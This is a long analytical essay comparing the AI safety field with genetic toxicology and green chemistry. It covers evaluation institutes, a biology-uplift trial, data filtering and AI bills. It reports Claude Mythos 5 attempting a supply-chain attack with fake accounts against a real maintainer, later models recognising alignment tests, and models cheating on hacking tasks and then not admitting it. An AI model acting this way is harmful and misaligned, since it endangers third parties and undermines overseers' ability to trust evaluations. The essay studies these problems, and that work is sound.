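| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing. It is a research organization inside a government department, and companies volunteer their models. |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing under any act of Congress. It also tests models by agreement. |
| European AI Office | Documents about the most capable models and access to test them, backed by fines. |

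The British institute's position looked strong as long as companies cooperated. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Two weeks later, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a senior US official who told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

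One of the models was Claude Opus 5.5. METR, a small American non-profit, published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on September 22, the day Anthropic launched the model, so it apparently saw the model before the British government did. By late October AISI had results for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 and had seen their full written reasoning, which would have been hard to get without Anthropic's help. But AISI had lost the chance to find a problem before the release, when Anthropic could still have fixed it.

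### A biology test at the laboratory bench

Genetic toxicologists could check the Ames test against tumours in rodents. AI evaluators have no list of past disasters to check their tests against for a danger such as bioterrorism, so they measure something that comes before the harm, usually how well a model answers written questions. Zhang and colleagues note that a leading model did better on a test of practical virology than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. This result is alarming if good answers let an untrained person do the work.

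Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

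The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the main outcome or in any single task. Growing cells came closest to a significant difference, and the group with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. That group got further at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, which suggests the models helped people get started more than they helped them finish.

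The trial was too small to show that the AI models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that AI gave a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slight hindrance, no effect or a doubling, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

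Zhang and colleagues, using models from the same period, got a much more worrying result. Their 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some for up to 13 hours, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Solving a written problem mostly requires knowing what to do, whereas a novice in a laboratory also has to keep cells free of bacteria and notice when they look unhealthy. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

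Hong's result should not be applied to the models of December 2026, because the participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Some of the participants' difficulties came from the models' errors. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer, specialized systems make far fewer such errors. Better text may help less with a lack of manual skill. It is hard to say how much less, because users can now photograph a dish of cells and ask what is wrong with it, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

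The trial also excluded people with training, who may gain more from a model because they can tell when it is wrong. It didn't test acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. The gap between written tests and laboratory work carries over to newer models, which is a reason to repeat the trial with each generation. But an eight-week trial with 153 people is slow and expensive, and the companies had replaced most of the models in this one before the results came out.

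### When models recognize the test

In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 used its internet access to attempt a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. The maintainer refused the code. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

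To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation without an internet connection. When a long task outgrows a model's memory, software replaces the record so far with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real maintainer with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, when asked about an attack, Mythos 5 usually said that it would be out of bounds and harm a real person. When left to continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model what would be wrong is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do. Five of the other six models in this experiment showed the same mismatch between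 answers and actions to some degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Among later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the task might be an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model respects its limits. Models that reason this way generally don't attack, so the institute could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the change.

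A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of the runs it treats as ordinary work, and never attacks when it recognizes an alignment test. Then:

measured attack rate = 60% × share of runs in which the model does not recognize the test

Evaluators will measure an attack rate of 57 percent if the model recognizes 5 percent of the tests, but only 3 percent if it recognizes 95 percent. The attack rate in customers' ordinary work will still be 60 percent.

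A model may recognize a test without writing that down, so evaluators could miss some of these cases if they only discard runs in which the model mentions being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test in only 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Part of that difference probably arises because the question prompts the model to consider something it had not considered during the task.

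Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fake. It might behave better on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such attacks as important evidence. There is good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 had also written that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

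A score of zero may not mean that a model lacks harmful tendencies. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the obstacles in its written reasoning were mostly practical, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past them. Capability tests can also overstate ability, because a high score may partly reflect skill at getting round the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the institute checked five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

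All these results are better evidence of danger than of safety. One attack on a stranger proves that a model can behave this way, but a model that attacks no one could be well trained, aware that it is being tested, or too incompetent to attack.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Evaluators can learn little about how a company made a model by testing the finished model from outside, so they need access inside the company. METR had such access at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and used it to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model.

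According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spend eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

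Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these numbers. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anyone worried about the pace of AI should take that reason seriously, but a company would also want these redactions for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

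The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but it limited the damage by allowing METR to disclose that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR (2025) had judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report to be justified on balance.

The access did reveal something the public would otherwise have missed. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In its confidential report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two but noted that the true figure might plausibly exceed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but most readers would have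 taken it to mean a noticeably smaller speedup.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a previous report more strongly because it thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey offered so little evidence. METR has therefore been willing to criticize Anthropic while relying on its goodwill for access, though the company still decides whether to grant that access again. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR test internal models, and backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* indicates that they, like Anthropic, could approve which non-public evidence was published.

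### Removing hacking material from training

Most safeguards leave a dangerous capability in place and control who can use it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has built-in classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The related model Mythos 5 ships without them, but only to invited users who do defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This approach controls exposure. As usual with such controls, defenders can still use the dangerous capability, but somebody can switch the safeguards off. Anthropic describes running without them as standard for hacking tests, and the July incident happened under such conditions.

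Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Moonshot therefore could not rely on classifiers and tried to make the model itself less hazardous. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice tasks but kept the general coding skills.

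Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering by training a parallel version without it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the filtered version solved 81 percent. The comparison is a good one because the two versions were otherwise similar. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

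The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent. Without filtering, the new training would have added 57.2 points to that score. Filtering reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the model Moonshot released is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and patience, which a company can't filter out if it wants to sell a good coding model.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own measurements it succeeded, because DeepSeek's rival open model scored higher, at 85.7 percent. Attackers can still download that more capable model. The Chinese government's proposal a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware may also have encouraged Moonshot, although companies normally settle their training data much earlier than that.

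Filtering the training data has an advantage over classifiers here, because Moonshot did it once and it applies to every copy of the model without anyone supervising the user. A determined user could train the missing material back in, but that takes more skill and money than deleting a classifier.

### Laws in force and bills in Congress

The strictest law in force is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to reduce the serious risks they find, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and order a model off the European market.

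California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarize the results when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they may do all the testing themselves.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, Transformer compared three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws alone. They differ in how much they would require:

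| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

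The MONITOR Act would put AI developers in roughly the same position as drug companies. If regulators had to approve models based partly on alignment tests, test recognition would become a much more serious problem, because a developer could win approval for a model that had only learned to tell when it was being tested. The SAFE AI Act would partly address this by letting evaluators see how a company trains its models, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic would by then have made about three years' worth of progress at its earlier rate.

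Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that the draft would require no licence for evaluators and would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

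The court requirement would be hard to meet. Evaluators can seldom prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and the strongest evidence is mostly inside the companies. The EPA had similar trouble proving unreasonable risk under the Toxic Substances Control Act. There are respectable arguments for a high standard of proof, since a regulator with a low one could block useful models on weak evidence or for political reasons, but here a company that the law would regulate was proposing the standard.

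The leak is good evidence that Anthropic tried to shape the rules but much weaker evidence that it succeeded. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. Outsiders also learned of the draft early enough to object.

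## Comparing the three cases: which lessons carry over

| | Genetic toxicology | Green chemistry | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Eminent geneticists vouched for it, and a cheap test gave it results | Chemists could present familiar work as a remedy for pollution | Senior researchers and major conferences have taken it up, but people dispute its boundaries |
| **Regulators** | Drug laws and European chemical laws require its tests | Agencies offer grants and prizes | British and American institutes test by agreement; the EU can compel |
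| **Homes** | Government laboratories, companies, other disciplines' departments | Chemistry departments | Non-profits, universities, AI developers, government institutes |
| **Founding aim** | Mostly lost: cancer displaced inherited mutations | Partly kept: less waste and some safer solvents, but few molecules designed to be harmless | Too early to tell |

Genetic toxicologists got laws that require their tests and green chemists got grants and prizes, yet both fields neglected what their founders had cared about most. Their different ties to regulators therefore don't explain the neglect. The difficulty and expense of the neglected work explain it better. Frickel compares what the mutagen campaign achieved with what Crow's 1968 article requested, and finds that it largely got everything except the monitoring of human populations. Monitoring bore most directly on inherited damage, but Crow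 had warned that it would be difficult and expensive. In green chemistry, designing harmless molecules was also the hard part, because chemists had to learn toxicology to do it.

If AI safety follows the same path, its research will shift from its founders' main worry, systems more capable than people, toward work that costs less and is easier to check. Two cases are weak evidence for that prediction.

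### A recipe still under development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel in July 2014, when AI safety was barely a field. Muehlhauser asked who, apart from sociologists, might one day apply the theory of scientific movements to real problems. Frickel compared the theory to a recipe for getting experts to act together and change their field, and said it was "still under development". He thought the most obvious users would be academics who wanted to redirect research in their own discipline. Neither man mentioned AI, and the interview doesn't show that anyone at the institute later applied the theory.

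Frickel cautioned that single case studies cannot settle which conditions produce a scientific movement. He asked whether movements arise in the same way in different disciplines and countries, and whether some kinds of institution nurture them better than others. Maxim's comparison of American and French chemists has since answered a small part of this. No published study seems to compare genetic toxicology, green chemistry and AI safety, so any lesson about all three has to be drawn from separate studies written to answer different questions.

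Frickel pointed out that opponents organize too, and that climate change deniers had built an effective movement before climate scientists did. His point fits AI better than it fits either chemical case. The mutagen campaigners and the green chemists mostly met indifference within their own disciplines. AI safety researchers should probably expect more organized resistance, because they are asking for restraint in an industry with a lot of money at stake.

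### Keeping familiar methods

Green chemistry suggests that researchers change more readily when they can keep most of their methods. Its advocates described the twelve principles as tools and tied them to what chemists already did. One of the French chemists told Maxim that anyone who works on catalysis automatically respects one of the principles. The campaigners against mutagens also started with organisms they already had in their labs. Fruit flies have chromosomes large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and bacteria multiply by the million.

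These organisms were good for studying inheritance but often poor guides to human risk. Geneticists therefore had to invent new methods, including the liver extract in the Ames test. Some researchers implanted bacteria in a live animal, gave the animal the chemical, then killed it and checked the bacteria for mutations. Frickel reports that researchers developed roughly 200 test systems between 1971 and 1986 and competed hard to get them adopted. This is a serious counterexample, because the field grew quickly while its members kept changing their methods. Geneticists could gain a reputation by inventing a popular test, whereas a chemist who learned toxicology gained very little.

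Familiar methods can also make a change shallow. Howard-Grenville and colleagues interviewed a chemist who took up green chemistry teaching to solve a shortage of laboratory space and became a leader in it. He felt "sort of apologetic" because his own research still used toxic heavy elements and organic solvents.

The lesson carries over to AI safety only if it takes rewards into account. Machine-learning researchers already build benchmarks, so evaluations require little change in how they work. Training on human feedback required more, but developers adopted it because it improved their products. Research on how people actually use AI systems and come to harm requires methods that many technical researchers value less, and it seldom makes a model more capable. It may therefore be neglected, as toxicology has been in green chemistry.

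### Tests that the law requires

Frickel thinks success ended the mutagen movement. In his account, the movement began to end with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, because the EPA standardized the test protocols two years later, private laboratories took over the routine work, and activism faded. The Act led to much less testing than people expected, but drug regulation has kept demand for tests steady. The field has been secure since then but hasn't grown much. The Environmental Mutagen Society had about 1,000 members for most of the two decades before Frickel's book.

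The law is harder to blame for narrowing the field, because cancer funding was already pulling geneticists away from inherited damage. In 1950, 26 years before the Act, the geneticist H. J. Muller complained to Joshua Lederberg that his research depended on cancer grants, and that mutation work should not have to be "a tail to the cancer kite". The legal requirements later made the shift harder to reverse. But the required tests mostly narrowed what companies would pay for, and did not confine researchers to routine testing. In the 1990s the field's main interest moved from identifying hazards to working out how mutations happen at the molecular level.

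Legislators who want AI developers to run evaluations could reduce this problem by naming the harm in the law and letting a regulator change which test is required. They would still have to require some test, because informal guidelines like the EPA's of 1982 let companies do nothing.

### Broad labels

A broad label helped green chemistry win adherents who then ignored its founding aim. Maxim writes that the movement grew without toxicology, "losing its main original feature on the way". The American Chemical Society avoided certifying chemists or products as green. Howard-Grenville and colleagues suspect that stricter control would have slowed the movement's growth, and argue that a more central role for the society might have suppressed the variety that attracted people.

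But genetic toxicology drifted from its aim even though its label was narrow. The Environmental Mutagen Society kept its focus on environmental mutagens, too strictly for some members, and the field still moved to cancer research because the funding was there. A strict definition of AI safety would probably protect the field's aim no better if funders and employers wanted something else.

AI safety researchers tend to use the label "AI safety" narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that they often treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation or the concentration of power as marginal. *Studying People to Study AI* describes how critics objected to this focus on technology and the field then expanded into areas such as technical governance and the safety of whole systems. These critics drew attention to harms that the field had neglected, whereas many newcomers to green chemistry brought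 whatever they were already working on.

Whether such an expansion counts as drift depends on whose aim is the standard. Someone who joined to prevent human extinction may think it dilutes the field's work, while someone who studies discriminatory hiring software may think it corrects the field's priorities. Both would learn more from a count of how many people work on each harm, which green chemists never had, than from arguing over whether to call the change drift.

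### Companies as members

Inviting companies into the Environmental Mutagen Society gave the campaigners access and company scientists influence over the field. Frickel calls the decision prescient, for better and for worse. METR made a starker version of this bargain when it accepted Anthropic's redactions in return for access to internal data.

The invitation may matter less than it seems. In *What REACH can teach us about TSCA*, O'Reilly (2017), who writes as the last active member of the small industry group that helped to negotiate the details of the 1976 Act, says that industry's advocates "won the key arguments over the law's terms". A lobbyist may exaggerate a victory, but the Act's weak testing rules support his claim. These advocates did not need seats in a scientific society, so the geneticists could not have stopped them by excluding company scientists. The green chemistry case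 also weakens the evidence for a link between industry money and drift. Maxim's French interviewees had a good deal of company funding and the Americans had very little, yet both groups neglected toxicity.

Sharing a society with industry also did not silence industry's critics. Samuel Epstein, the society's first secretary, spent decades attacking the cancer research establishment and the drug industry. Marvin Legator, a former treasurer, helped people living near refineries and chemical plants document their illnesses, and he testified in lawsuits against polluters. Frickel notes that neither had to give up his scientific standing. But both worked mainly in universities, so the companies they criticized did not pay their salaries. Many AI safety researchers work for the developers whose models worry them, which makes them much more dependent on industry than Epstein and Legator were. The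 chemical cases therefore offer them little reassurance.

### Differences that weaken the lessons

A chemical behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, so laboratories can publish a protocol and repeat it for forty years. This is why mutagenicity testing could become a routine legal requirement. AI models sometimes recognize an evaluation and behave better during it, and a standard test with published details is easier to recognize. This difference weakens the lesson about required tests the most, because standardization, which made mutagenicity results more trustworthy, could make the results of alignment evaluations less trustworthy.

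The speed of AI development weakens the same lesson. A mutagenicity result stays true of a molecule, so regulators in dozens of countries can reuse it for decades. AI developers replace or retrain their models within months, and an old result may not apply to the new version. A required test would therefore secure work for evaluators only if regulators also required repeated testing. Fast change may also help, because researchers who often replace their tools have less to lose by learning another one. The lesson about familiar methods may therefore matter less in machine learning than it did in chemistry.

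AI safety research needs industry's cooperation more than the chemical cases suggest, because a few firms hold the most capable AI systems. Blum and Ames could study a flame retardant without its manufacturer's help, but only the developer can give evaluators full access to a closed model. Open-weight models are an exception because researchers can study them without anyone's permission.

Chemists and geneticists were also warning about kinds of harm that people had already seen, such as poisoned workers and tumours in laboratory animals, whereas the catastrophe that worried AI safety's founders has no precedent. The contrast is weaker for inherited mutations, because nobody had yet shown that chemicals cause them in people. Genetic toxicology lost its aim of preventing these mutations, so an unseen harm may be especially hard to keep at the centre of a field. The lesson about broad labels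 is also harder to apply to AI safety. Anyone with the right training can check whether a "green" solvent is toxic and so discover what the label left out, but there is no similar way to check whether AI safety researchers have neglected a disaster that has never happened.

Finally, the movements differ in where they started. Scientists close to computing had long worried about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. But the organized AI safety field formed largely around people outside machine learning. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls it an insular community that developed mainly outside the academy. It also cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the field's intellectual roots are connected to a second wave of eugenics.

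Several leaders of the mutagen campaign also had eugenic worries, but the remedies they proposed were databases, tests and monitoring. An idea's origins are weak evidence of what its later supporters want. *Whose Safety?* makes the more practical criticism that AI companies write their own safety frameworks without public deliberation. Of the four lessons, AI safety's start outside the field mainly weakens the one about familiar methods. Geneticists knew which of their colleagues' methods could stay, whereas the first advocates of AI safety had to find insiders who could tell them.

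### What two survivors cannot show

Imagine that 40 scientific movements start, that 30 of them recruit industry and 10 do not, and that most of them fail:

| | Started | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited industry | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Did not recruit industry | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In this example, recruiting industry makes no difference to whether a movement survives. But a sociologist who studied only the four survivors would find that three had recruited industry, and might well recommend it. Genetic toxicology and green chemistry both survived, so every lesson drawn from them has this weakness. Nobody seems to have collected failed movements against scientific harms to compare them with.

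The physicist Leo Szilard's campaign would belong in such a set. In 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission because it might lead to a bomb. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before*, some of them refused. He then proposed that journals receive papers but hold back the dangerous ones, which also depended on everyone's cooperation. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov noticed that American papers on fission were becoming scarce, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed his government harder. Szilard had influential colleagues and a message that physicists understood, both of which are supposed to help a movement, but he had no way to bring in the people who refused.

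Research on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, would make another useful comparison. In a dissertation on the subject, Abboud describes a small group with strong views in the early 1990s, then media attention, then action by regulators and industry in 1996. Genetic toxicology also had all three. But Abboud labels the period since 1996 "True Polarization", so a movement with similar beginnings can end up with a lasting split.

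A rival explanation is that the two successes were mainly due to environmental politics. Allen, reviewing Frickel, credits new money, new laboratories, environmental activism and government interest alongside the scientists' talent. Boudia and Jas argue that public concern about the environment in the late 1960s and 1970s gave researchers in environmental health a new standing. Maxim goes furthest and calls green chemistry a research community "fully created by external forces".

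Frickel suggested a way to investigate this in the 2014 interview. Political protests come in waves, partly because one movement encourages the next, and he wondered whether new academic fields do too. Social psychology and criminology both emerged in the 1930s, and universities began creating programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If most new fields appear in clusters, conditions outside science explain much of their timing. Frickel had not yet worked out how to collect the data.

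Politics is a weaker explanation for who benefited. Officials who wanted chemicals tested could have given the money to established toxicologists, who had no particular interest in genes. But the geneticists already had a society, short courses and an index of the literature when the agencies came looking for scientists to fund. Most likely, politics largely determined when money became available, and organizers influenced which scientists got it and what they did with it.

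A third case from the same period fits this reading. In 1975 a group made up almost entirely of life scientists met at Asilomar, California, to propose safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then held its own inquiry, with public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976. It adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular inspections of laboratories. The scientists started the process without controlling its outcome, although people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves.

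If this is right, AI safety researchers have less control over what happens to their field than a list of tactics to copy would suggest. A tactic that worked for Hollaender in 1969 may have worked because of the conditions at the time.

### AI as a toxic chemical

Some writers have compared AI with the chemicals themselves rather than comparing the movements. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020) is an early thought experiment about applying the laws for registering pesticides and other chemicals to AI. It is, by its own account, neither detailed nor well researched. One obstacle is that Europe's REACH regulation bases its requirements on tonnage, which an AI model doesn't have, and a single copy of a model can serve millions of people.

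*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* develops the analogy much further. Its title refers to PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont realized that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up. The essay argues that some harms from AI may build up unnoticed in the same way. For example, a hiring system that always ranks certain people slightly lower can do as much damage over time as one that openly rejects candidates, but it is harder to spot. The essay also mentions Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of AI with asbestos, which was extremely useful, ended up everywhere and is very hard to remove.

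The essay's best argument concerns the assumptions behind a measurement. Suppose that a dose of 100 units of radiation gives cancer to one person in 100, and that 10 million people receive 1 unit each. Nobody can measure the effect of so small a dose directly, so regulators have to assume something:

- If risk falls in proportion to dose, the risk at 1 unit is one in 10,000, and 1,000 people will get cancer.
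- If doses below 10 units are harmless, nobody will.

The choice of assumption largely determines the policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the proportional assumption and adopt fixed limits. According to the essay, the order cited no supporting evidence. AI developers have similar power when they choose how to evaluate their own models. The essay's remedy follows a 1983 report in which the National Academy of Sciences told agencies to separate the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it.

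This advice seems sound for AI, but the 1983 method also requires a measurable dose. Toxicologists can use milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but nobody has an equivalent unit for exposure to a chatbot. The essay itself objects that the number of models keeps growing while the list of chemicals is reasonably finite, that small changes can alter how safe a model is, and that limits on systems that produce text and images may restrict free expression. The first objection is the weakest, since tens of thousands of chemicals were already far too many for the EPA. The second is more serious because it undermines any approval based on an earlier version of a model.

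Drug regulation has the same difficulty. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* examines approval rules, which require a company to run a minimum set of experiments before it can get a licence. The paper gives several reasons to think that such rules, applied simplistically, would suit the most advanced AI models badly.

The chemical analogy also doesn't cover a subject that knows it is being tested, so there is reason to follow Aidinoff and Kaiser's advice to use several analogies at once. One of theirs is the polygraph, or lie detector. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of their essay published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how American courts began rejecting polygraph evidence in the 1920s because scientists did not generally accept the method, but employers used it anyway. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found little scientific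 evidence that the polygraph worked, and estimated that Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million of these tests a year, mostly to get a job.
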